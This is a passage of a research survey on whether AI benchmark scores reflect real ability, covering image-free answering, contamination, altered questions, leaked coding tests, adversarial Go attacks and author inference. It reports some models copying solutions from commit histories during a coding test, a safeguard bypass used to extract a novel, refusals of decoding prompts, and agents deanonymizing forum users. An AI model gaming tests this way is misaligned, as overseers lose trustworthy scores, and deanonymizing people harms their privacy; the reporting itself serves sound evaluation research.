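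Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Standard training penalizes a model more heavily the less probable it considered the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that ignores images has a larger average penalty than the best model that uses them by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V gives about the answer A to someone who already knows the question Q. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the text leaves both answers equally likely, the image is worth one bit of information. If the text makes one answer 90% likely, the image is worth 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is worth only 0.08, so the model gains very little by looking. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so nothing teaches the model to decline them, which is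 what Ahmed and colleagues train models to do.

Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without the images, first with the usual prompt and then with a prompt that stated the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions in 30 subjects, the usual prompt did better in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model that proceeds as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. The experiment cannot establish this, partly because the second prompt also asked for a written reason. But it does expose a weakness in a common safeguard, in which benchmark designers ask models to guess without the image and delete the questions they get right. This can leave in questions that a model would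 answer correctly if it were not told that the image was missing.

### Correcting the mirage score

Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score as its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. This measures how much of the model's score remains when the images are removed. A model that gets 50% without images and 70% with them has a mirage score of 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71.

This overstates what the text contributes, because it treats lucky guesses as surviving ability. With four options, guessing gives 25%. Subtracting that from both figures gives

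(0.50 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.56.

The distortion is worse on yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right 50% of the time. A model that could only guess without the image and scored 70% with it would also have a mirage score of 0.71, even though everything it knew came from the image. The radiology benchmark in *Mirage* consisted entirely of yes-or-no questions.

The correction makes a large difference to the results on MMMU-Pro, where each question had four options.

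| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Asadi and colleagues report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images provided, and they conclude that the non-visual part of each score is larger. On MMMU-Pro, this conclusion fails for two of these three models after the correction. Gemini 3 Pro gets 19.6 points above chance from the text and another 36.4 from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, the clinical benchmark, their counts contradict the claim even without the correction, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from them.

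Smaller models show the same effect. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), the accuracy of a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fell from 48.7% to 32.9% on four-option medical questions when the images were removed. Its mirage score is 0.68, but only 0.33 after subtracting chance. Two other models fell to 21.9%, below chance, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position. Their corrected scores would be negative, so the correction works badly when a model's choices no longer depend on the question.

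Even a corrected score can reflect both legitimate evidence and accidental cues in the wording, so it does not measure cheating. Many clinical questions include a patient's age, symptoms and history, which a doctor would also use.

### A text-only model against radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark called ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it outscored the frontier multimodal models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test answers.

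*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported the human scores. Its "radiologists" were three residents, doctors still training in the specialty. On 200 sampled cases, they scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, an average of 70.9%. The residents had no comparable chance to study the benchmark's patterns. Answering 100,000 practice questions would have taken each of them 208 days at one question a minute, eight hours a day.

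The practice was especially useful because the training and test questions had the same source. GPT-4o wrote both sets from radiologists' reports, without using the X-rays. If GPT-4o tended to phrase correct options in a certain way, or to invent certain kinds of wrong ones, a model could learn these patterns from the training questions and exploit them in the test. The test questions were held out, so the model had not seen them before, but they could still contain the patterns it had learned.

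The comparison is therefore a sound check on the benchmark, though an unfair contest between a machine and doctors. It shows that a model can score above the residents' average without being able to read an X-ray. This weakens Pal and colleagues' earlier claim that AI had reached a milestone by surpassing experts. They based that claim on MedGemma, a medical model that does process images, which scored 83.84% on the residents' cases. MedGemma may well read X-rays better than the residents, but a higher score on ReXVQA is not enough to prove it.

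The small model answered the questions in an unintended way, but it is unclear whether this required a superhuman ability. People may be unable to learn faint patterns from 100,000 examples. To find out, researchers would have to let people practise on the questions without X-rays and then test them the same way, which nobody in this comparison did.

A crude rule can match experts when the questions don't suit them. In *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians answered questions about three-dimensional brain scans and averaged 48.9% on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice items. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question, without seeing any scan, would score 49.4% on the public test set. The clinicians' low score is weak evidence of how well they read scans, because the answer key for many questions came from software measurements or clinical examinations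 that nobody could reproduce by looking at a scan. Abbasi and colleagues had already balanced the answers to remove cues, which cut text-only accuracy across the whole benchmark from over 80% to 44.6%, where chance was 39.5%.

### Knowledge and patterns

A model that succeeds without an image may be using what it knows about the world or what it has learned about the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate these two explanations in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. Any gain over the same model before training comes from patterns in the benchmark.

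The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos. Over half of the answers to its counting questions are "2", so a model could score well on them without learning to count accurately. Training added little on MMMU, the benchmark MMMU-Pro is based on, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from the model's original training.

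The two explanations have different consequences for an overseer. A habit of answering "2" is useless outside the benchmark. Broad knowledge, possibly broader than any person's, will help the model on other tasks, but it doesn't show that the model can see.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Researchers first run every model in a comparison on the benchmark without images. They delete every question that any model answered correctly, then test the models on the remaining questions with images. They can also delete questions that a trained text-only model answers correctly, but this step is optional. Asadi and colleagues applied the basic version to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models on three benchmarks, which deleted 74% to 77% of the questions.

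Much of this deletion would occur even on a benchmark with no cues. Three models guessing independently among four options would all miss a question with probability 0.75³ = 0.42, so the procedure would delete the other 58%. On MMMU-Pro it deleted 75%.

The deletions also leave only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. In some of them, the text may point towards a wrong answer. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on the microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so a lack of visual skill cannot fully explain the result. Similarly, text-only accuracy is 5.21%, far below chance, on a set of 1,000 medical questions that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered and repaired for *MedQA-MM*. Such a set can test whether a model resists misleading text, but it underestimates how well the model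 interprets images in ordinary cases.

B-Clean changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that cues had inflated the original ranking. The evidence for this is thin. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a lead of about five questions out of 428.

Asadi and colleagues accept that B-Clean may not remove every cue, and that the cleaned scores can only be used to compare the models included in the cleaning. Adding another model changes the benchmark. They also recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks, because models keep being trained on public ones.

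Brown and colleagues used a control that would also help with B-Clean. They deleted 54% of VSI-Bench using filters that targeted predictable answers, then compared this with deleting the same number of questions at random. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points after filtering, but stayed at 12.4 on average after random deletion. The benchmark's smaller size therefore doesn't explain the wider gap. An equivalent control for B-Clean would be to let random guessers choose which questions to delete.

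### Answer options without the question

Other researchers have removed the question and shown models only the answer options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found that four openly available models did better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct in 11 of 12 tests. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models on the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 0.557 on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing would score about 0.25.

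When the models saw only the answer options, letting them reason step by step improved their scores in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped in most combinations when they also saw the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score slightly. These results suggest that the models were not working hard to exploit the options, because more reasoning should have helped if they were.

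Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. In some, the models relied on trivial cues. For example, one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. In others, the models eliminated false statements, recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. Given only oil, coal, trees and aluminium, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the question probably asked for a renewable resource, and chose trees.

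When a model tried to reconstruct the question before answering, its version matched the meaning of the original in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of the cases it answered wrongly. On the harder MMLU benchmark, the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question does not always come from a flaw in the test or a shortcut. Reconstructing a science question requires understanding how the options are related, which draws on the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

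This is a good reply to anyone who treats every point above chance as cheating, but it has gaps. A model that favours "trees" for some other reason may then write a question to fit that answer, so the match does not prove that the model reconstructed the question first. The models may also have seen the questions in training, although none of their reconstructions matched an original word for word. And written reasoning does not always reliably show how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked, among other things, that the explanations supported the chosen answers and mentioned planted cues, but still treat the explanations only as "soft evidence".

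The reply also works better for some benchmarks than for others. A model that infers a hidden science question has shown some knowledge of science. A model that infers a likely diagnosis from the wording of a radiology question may have shown medical knowledge, but it has not shown that it can read a scan. A high score does not establish a superhuman skill in either case, because students with partial knowledge also make informed guesses from the options. Without human scores on the same options-only tests, nobody can tell whether the models guess better.

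Reading a model's explanations can also help repair a question. One ARC item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, explaining that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

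### Whether models rely on the cues

A partial-input test shows that a cue is sufficient to produce an answer, but not that a model relies on the cue when it has the full input. Someone who could guess a diagnosis from the wording of a question might still look carefully at the X-ray.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why the inference fails. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers trained a separate model on the hypotheses alone, so its score described the data and not the models that saw both sentences. *Mirage* avoids this problem by testing the same model with and without images. But a question with a missing image is unlike most of what the model was trained on, and may bring out behaviour it would not otherwise show. GPT-5.1's score dropped when it was told that the image was missing,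 which shows how sensitive that behaviour can be. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly argues that the output alone does not reveal whether a model ignored an image it had.

A better test of reliance on a cue keeps the cue but changes the correct answer. Srikanth and Rudinger took 600 items that a simple or partial-input model could solve. They rewrote the context, such as the premise, so that the correct label changed, but kept the sentence containing the cue. A model that relied on the cue would have kept its old answer. A language model trained on the full inputs got about three-quarters or more of the edited items right for most types of change, but only 42% when the label changed from undetermined to true. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs", which show that the model might be ignoring the context but don't prove that it is.

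Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing one part of an input, such as the premise, with the same part of an unrelated item and counting how often a model changed its answer. Across ten datasets, how much models relied on partial cues depended mainly on the data. As GPT-3, an early large language model, received more worked examples, its answers depended less on the replaced part, even as its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. So neither a strong cue in the data nor a good score predicts how much a model depends on that cue.

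Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on medical image questions. A group of openly available models averaged 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. The small drop without the image might suggest that the models hardly used it. The researchers then edited individual cues while keeping the correct answer the same. In 306 questions where the correct option was longer or more specific than the others, they reworded wrong options to remove the difference. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points, and the models chose the reworded options 9.47 points more often, so they had relied on that cue to some extent even when they had the image. Removing two other kinds of cue lowered accuracy by 3.50 and 4.77 points.

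These effects are much smaller than the text-only score would suggest. They may understate the models' total reliance on cues, because a model that loses one cue can use another. They may also overstate the effect of length, because rewording a wrong option can make it more plausible for other reasons.

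## Experiments with altered or new questions

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the context around a cue to see whether a model relied on the cue. Researchers test for memorization in a similar way, by asking questions that a memorized answer no longer fits. Their main worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination makes memorization possible but does not prove it, because a question can appear in the training data without the model memorizing it.

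There are three common designs:

- Rewording a question while keeping its answer shows whether a model depends on the exact wording. A model that recognizes the problem can still recall the answer.
- Changing the numbers or conditions makes the stored answer wrong, though a memorized method may still work.
- Writing new questions after a model's training ended rules out recall of those questions, but the new ones may be harder.

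Researchers then compare scores on the old and new questions. The gap measures how much memory raised the score, so it can be small even when the model has memorized most of the test. In the earlier example of recall and inference, a model that could work out 95% of the answers and recall 75% of them would score 98.75% on the old test and 95% on a new one, a gap of only 3.75 points.

### New school problems: GSM1k

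GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, including 1,319 test problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and the researchers kept them private.

Zhang and colleagues carefully checked that the new problems were not harder than the old ones. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People trying to pick out the one new problem in a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Two older models, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

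The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests partial memorization. Phi-2, a small model whose score fell 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not relying on memorization alone.

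The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have reasoned well enough that memory added little. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks: GSM-Symbolic

Later that year, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

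They were also struck by how much a model's score varied between altered sets, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Chance can produce a spread that large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

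The average drop also looks less general than it first did. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with statistics that allow for some templates being harder than others. The change was statistically significant in only eight. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. The drop in phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote code and left the arithmetic to a computer. Only two models seemed to be relying purely on learned patterns. Because 100 templates is a small sample, a drop that isn't significant may still be real, but the results no longer support a general conclusion about language models.

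Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops in accuracy after adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. Every model did worse with such remarks, one by more than 65%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun, suggests that ambiguity caused most of this drop. Because the original remarks were never public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and at first the models did about as badly as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed any remark that a sensible reader might take into account, such as a second price for the same item. On the remaining 117 of 945 problems, the models lost at most two points. One of these models was the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so progress in AI cannot explain the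 difference. GPT-5.5 may have kept only the easiest remarks, but a more lenient filter that kept 36% of the problems also left no significant drop.

The available comparisons only partly support critics who object that people also do worse on altered problems. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), five models did much worse when the numbers in a problem changed, while people showed no significant decline. *GSM-Plus* (2024) tested eight kinds of change and found people more robust than the models to several, including distractors, reversed problems and missing information. Its models held up well when only the numbers or the wording changed.

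More recent models cope well with surface changes but still struggle with other alterations. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, on 4,473 variants of 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and odd formatting. But conflicting instructions reduced all four models' accuracy to below 80% of its normal level, and all four tended to calculate an answer to questions with an impossible premise.

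### Scrambled text and changed conditions

A test can also alter the text so heavily that reading it becomes a task in itself. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and reversed the letters of each word, interleaved two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag. They told the models how to decode the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well, Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and open-weight models (those anyone can download) lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. A model may fail this test because it has trouble reading the text, not because it is bad at mathematics. Memorization also remains possible, since a model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and may remember its answer.

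Changing a condition can expose a habit that doesn't come from a stored question. In February 2026, many chatbots advised a person who wanted to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car at home. A model that answers "drive" may have accounted for the need to bring the car, or it may default to the cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, distinguished between these explanations with 100 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removed the hidden constraint and reversed the better choice.

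Claude Opus 4.6 correctly chose the cautious option in every trial where the constraint applied, but also chose it in 18% of trials where the constraint had been removed. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 92% and 31%, so its average accuracy across both versions was about 80%. Human raters chose the cautious option in 96% of ratings when it was right and 10% when it was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only one of the ten models that distinguished the two versions as well as the raters did. The human figures are inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

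### Software tests that leaked

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to public software. A model receives the code from before the repair and a description of the fault, and hidden tests check its solution. The original repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. The first was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). For example, some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

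The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task and its solution from little more than the task's ID.

These two problems can compound each other. Faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve a task honestly, but a model that has memorized the original fix may meet requirements missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model correctly recalled in its chain of thought roughly when the software's developers had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that improvements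 increasingly reflected "how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". It gave examples but did not estimate how much memorization had raised the models' scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models looked up solutions during the test in the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code, and copied them.

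In late 2026, models still scored much lower on altered software tasks than on familiar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 89 programming tasks with versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder, since the comparison lacks the human solve rates that made GSM1k convincing.

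More direct evidence suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro remembered hidden tests. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checked. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in 1 of 63. Some of these could be good guesses, because vocal ranges also appear in textbooks. But an earlier investigation by Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model kept following such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a guess.

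### Reciting text from memory

*Benchleaking* also measured how much of each test four base models could recite. A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in its input.

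| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 tests | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

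ERNIE recited several HumanEval problems in their original order and kept a misspelling, "examble". It had the highest average score of the four models, but the lowest once the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. This adjustment is too harsh as a measure of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorized. It can also be too lenient, because a model may have memorized an item without reciting it in this experiment.

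Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues extracted much longer texts in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026) by prompting four commercial models to continue well-known books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word after they bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 70.3% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

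Many people have memorized the whole Quran, which is about as long as that novel, but people probably cannot match the breadth of the models' recall. Claude also recited other books almost in full, and ERNIE reproduced more than a thousand GSM8K problems and hundreds of questions from other tests. The models did this without the years of deliberate practice that a person needs to memorize a single long text. No experiment has compared models with expert memorizers on the same task, but the case for superhuman ability is stronger for this kind of recall than for most subskills. Long-context recall, where the text is in the model's input, is a separate ability.

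### Private tests and later tests

One remedy is to use questions that a model cannot have seen. A private test uses unpublished questions, while a time-split test compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on new mathematics competitions and found that many had done better on AIME 2024 than expected from their results on the 2025 contest, often by 10–20%.

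Splitting problems by date works poorly if difficulty also changes. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its cutoff. All the models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the pattern was mixed or reversed for some other contests. Only 29 problems were recent enough to be clean for every model, so a model that solves half of such problems on average would often score nine percentage points too high or too low by luck.

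New tests may also become partly contaminated within months of release, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). Altered questions have the same weakness. GSM-Symbolic was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) could not determine whether the model's steady performance on it came from reasoning or familiarity.

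Secrecy slows this down but has drawbacks. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that run them and trust the companies not to train on them. Outsiders also cannot check a secret test for mistakes, which OpenAI's audits show can be common. Hiding the questions also does not hide patterns they share with published ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three leading models to guess a missing answer option. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on public benchmarks, but the researchers suspect that patterns in some new problems still helped.

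Success in mathematical research is the hardest kind to explain by recall. AI systems have recently proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and no model could have memorized a proof that did not exist. These results refute the idea that models can only recite, but they do not show how a model earned its score on a public benchmark, because the same model can reason about one problem and remember the answer to another. Memory may also contribute to a new proof by supplying methods and partial results from more papers than any mathematician has read, which would be a legitimate use of superhuman recall.

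### Beating superhuman Go programs

New questions can rule out memorized answers and still miss a serious gap in a system's skill. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

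A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer, and the strategy also worked against other superhuman programs.

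KataGo evidently lacked a general way to tell whether a group was in danger. People learn to count the empty points around a group of any shape, but KataGo's evaluations, though excellent in ordinary positions, failed on large rings. Searching many moves ahead did not reliably prevent these errors, because KataGo used the same faulty evaluation on the positions it reached.

Memorization doesn't explain this failure, because almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and KataGo had played well in countless new positions. Those positions came from normal play, where such rings are rare. More normal games would probably have confirmed KataGo's strength without exposing the gap, so finding it took an opponent that searched for weaknesses.

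The gap was also hard to close. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training, but a new adversary still won 91% of games. Adversaries won 81% against a version trained through repeated rounds of fresh attacks, and 78% against a program with a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but most of the successful new ones were variations on the ring attack.

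## Direct measurements of single abilities

KataGo was known to play better Go than people because professionals had been losing to such programs for years. Most abilities of language models have no comparable record, so researchers have to collect human baselines for them. They have collected baselines, with mixed success, for predicting text, identifying its author, using a very long document and recognizing a test.

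### Next-word prediction

Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-2, an early model, chooses among about 50,000 of them. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) turned this training task into a game. They paid 60 people, some from their own lab and others from a Facebook group, $30 an hour to guess each next token in random web pages. The players saw the right answer after each guess.

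The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% on the same kind of text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters and was tiny by 2022 standards, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each all scored between 26% and 32%.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so scoring only its top guess misses much of what it does. The usual score for these probabilities is perplexity, where lower is better. It equals 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂ p and p is the probability the predictor gave to the token that came next. Someone who always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

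Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so a second game asked people to compare just two tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2. Such comparisons are enough in principle, because a person's probability for the true token y is

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)],

where the sum runs over every token x, including y itself. Suppose there are only three words. If a player thinks "floor" is half as likely as the true word, "mat", and "moon" is a tenth as likely, then "mat" has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.625. For the full vocabulary, the researchers took a sample of alternatives from GPT-2 and weighted the answers to correct for how often GPT-2 produces each one.

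People also did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2 by this measure. This result is less reliable than the first because the players could choose only from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%, some found the scoring hard to understand, and perplexity heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how badly people handle probabilities rather than how badly they predict text.

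Using tokens also favors models over people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap in the first game shrank considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it may have favored the players.

The label "superhuman" is still justified here because GPT-3 was right almost twice as often as the human players, although they were not experts and nobody has trained at guessing tokens the way a grandmaster trains at chess. Shlegeris and colleagues think it very unlikely that even the best people could beat models much larger than the small ones they tested. An earlier estimate had put people ahead, with a perplexity of about 12 to GPT-3's 20.5, but it was based on asking people how human some sentences looked and then extrapolating far beyond the weak models that supplied the data.

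Prediction matters because it draws on many other abilities. Completing "The capital of Burkina Faso is" takes recall, completing a sum takes arithmetic, and continuing an angry email takes some idea of who is writing and to whom. A person can write coherently by finding one good continuation, but a model in training has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, so any feature of the text that shifts the odds is useful, including features that readers ignore. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that researchers who study a model's internals should expect it to encode more information about a text than the researchers notice themselves.

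The same breadth makes the score hard to interpret, because a total does not show which of the abilities behind it are superhuman. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may win because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly.

### Inferring facts about authors

Knowing who someone is makes it easier to predict what they will write next. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how much models could work out about people from their ordinary Reddit posts. In one example, a commenter complained of getting stuck at a nasty intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

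The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 people and looked for eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 answers in the key, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The comments were old enough to have been in its training data, but a check for memorization found only a few common links and quotations.

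These figures cannot show that GPT-4 was better than people. The answer key was the researchers' own conclusions from reading the profiles, so no model could score higher than they did, and any correct inference they had missed counted as an error. The researchers could also see which forum each comment came from, such as one about Houston, and could search the web in difficult cases, while GPT-4 saw only the comments. The researchers needed the forum's name to reach 51 of the answers, and GPT-4 worked out many of these from the text alone. That suggests an ability beyond the researchers', but a fair test would need the commenters' true details and people limited to the same text.

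Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 did the work 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost. They also tested it on text from which a commercial tool had deleted every place name, date and organization it could detect. GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%, by using hints such as regional slang. An overseer who trusted the tool would wrongly believe that the text no longer contained clues to the location.

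By 2026, models could often name the author of anonymous posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

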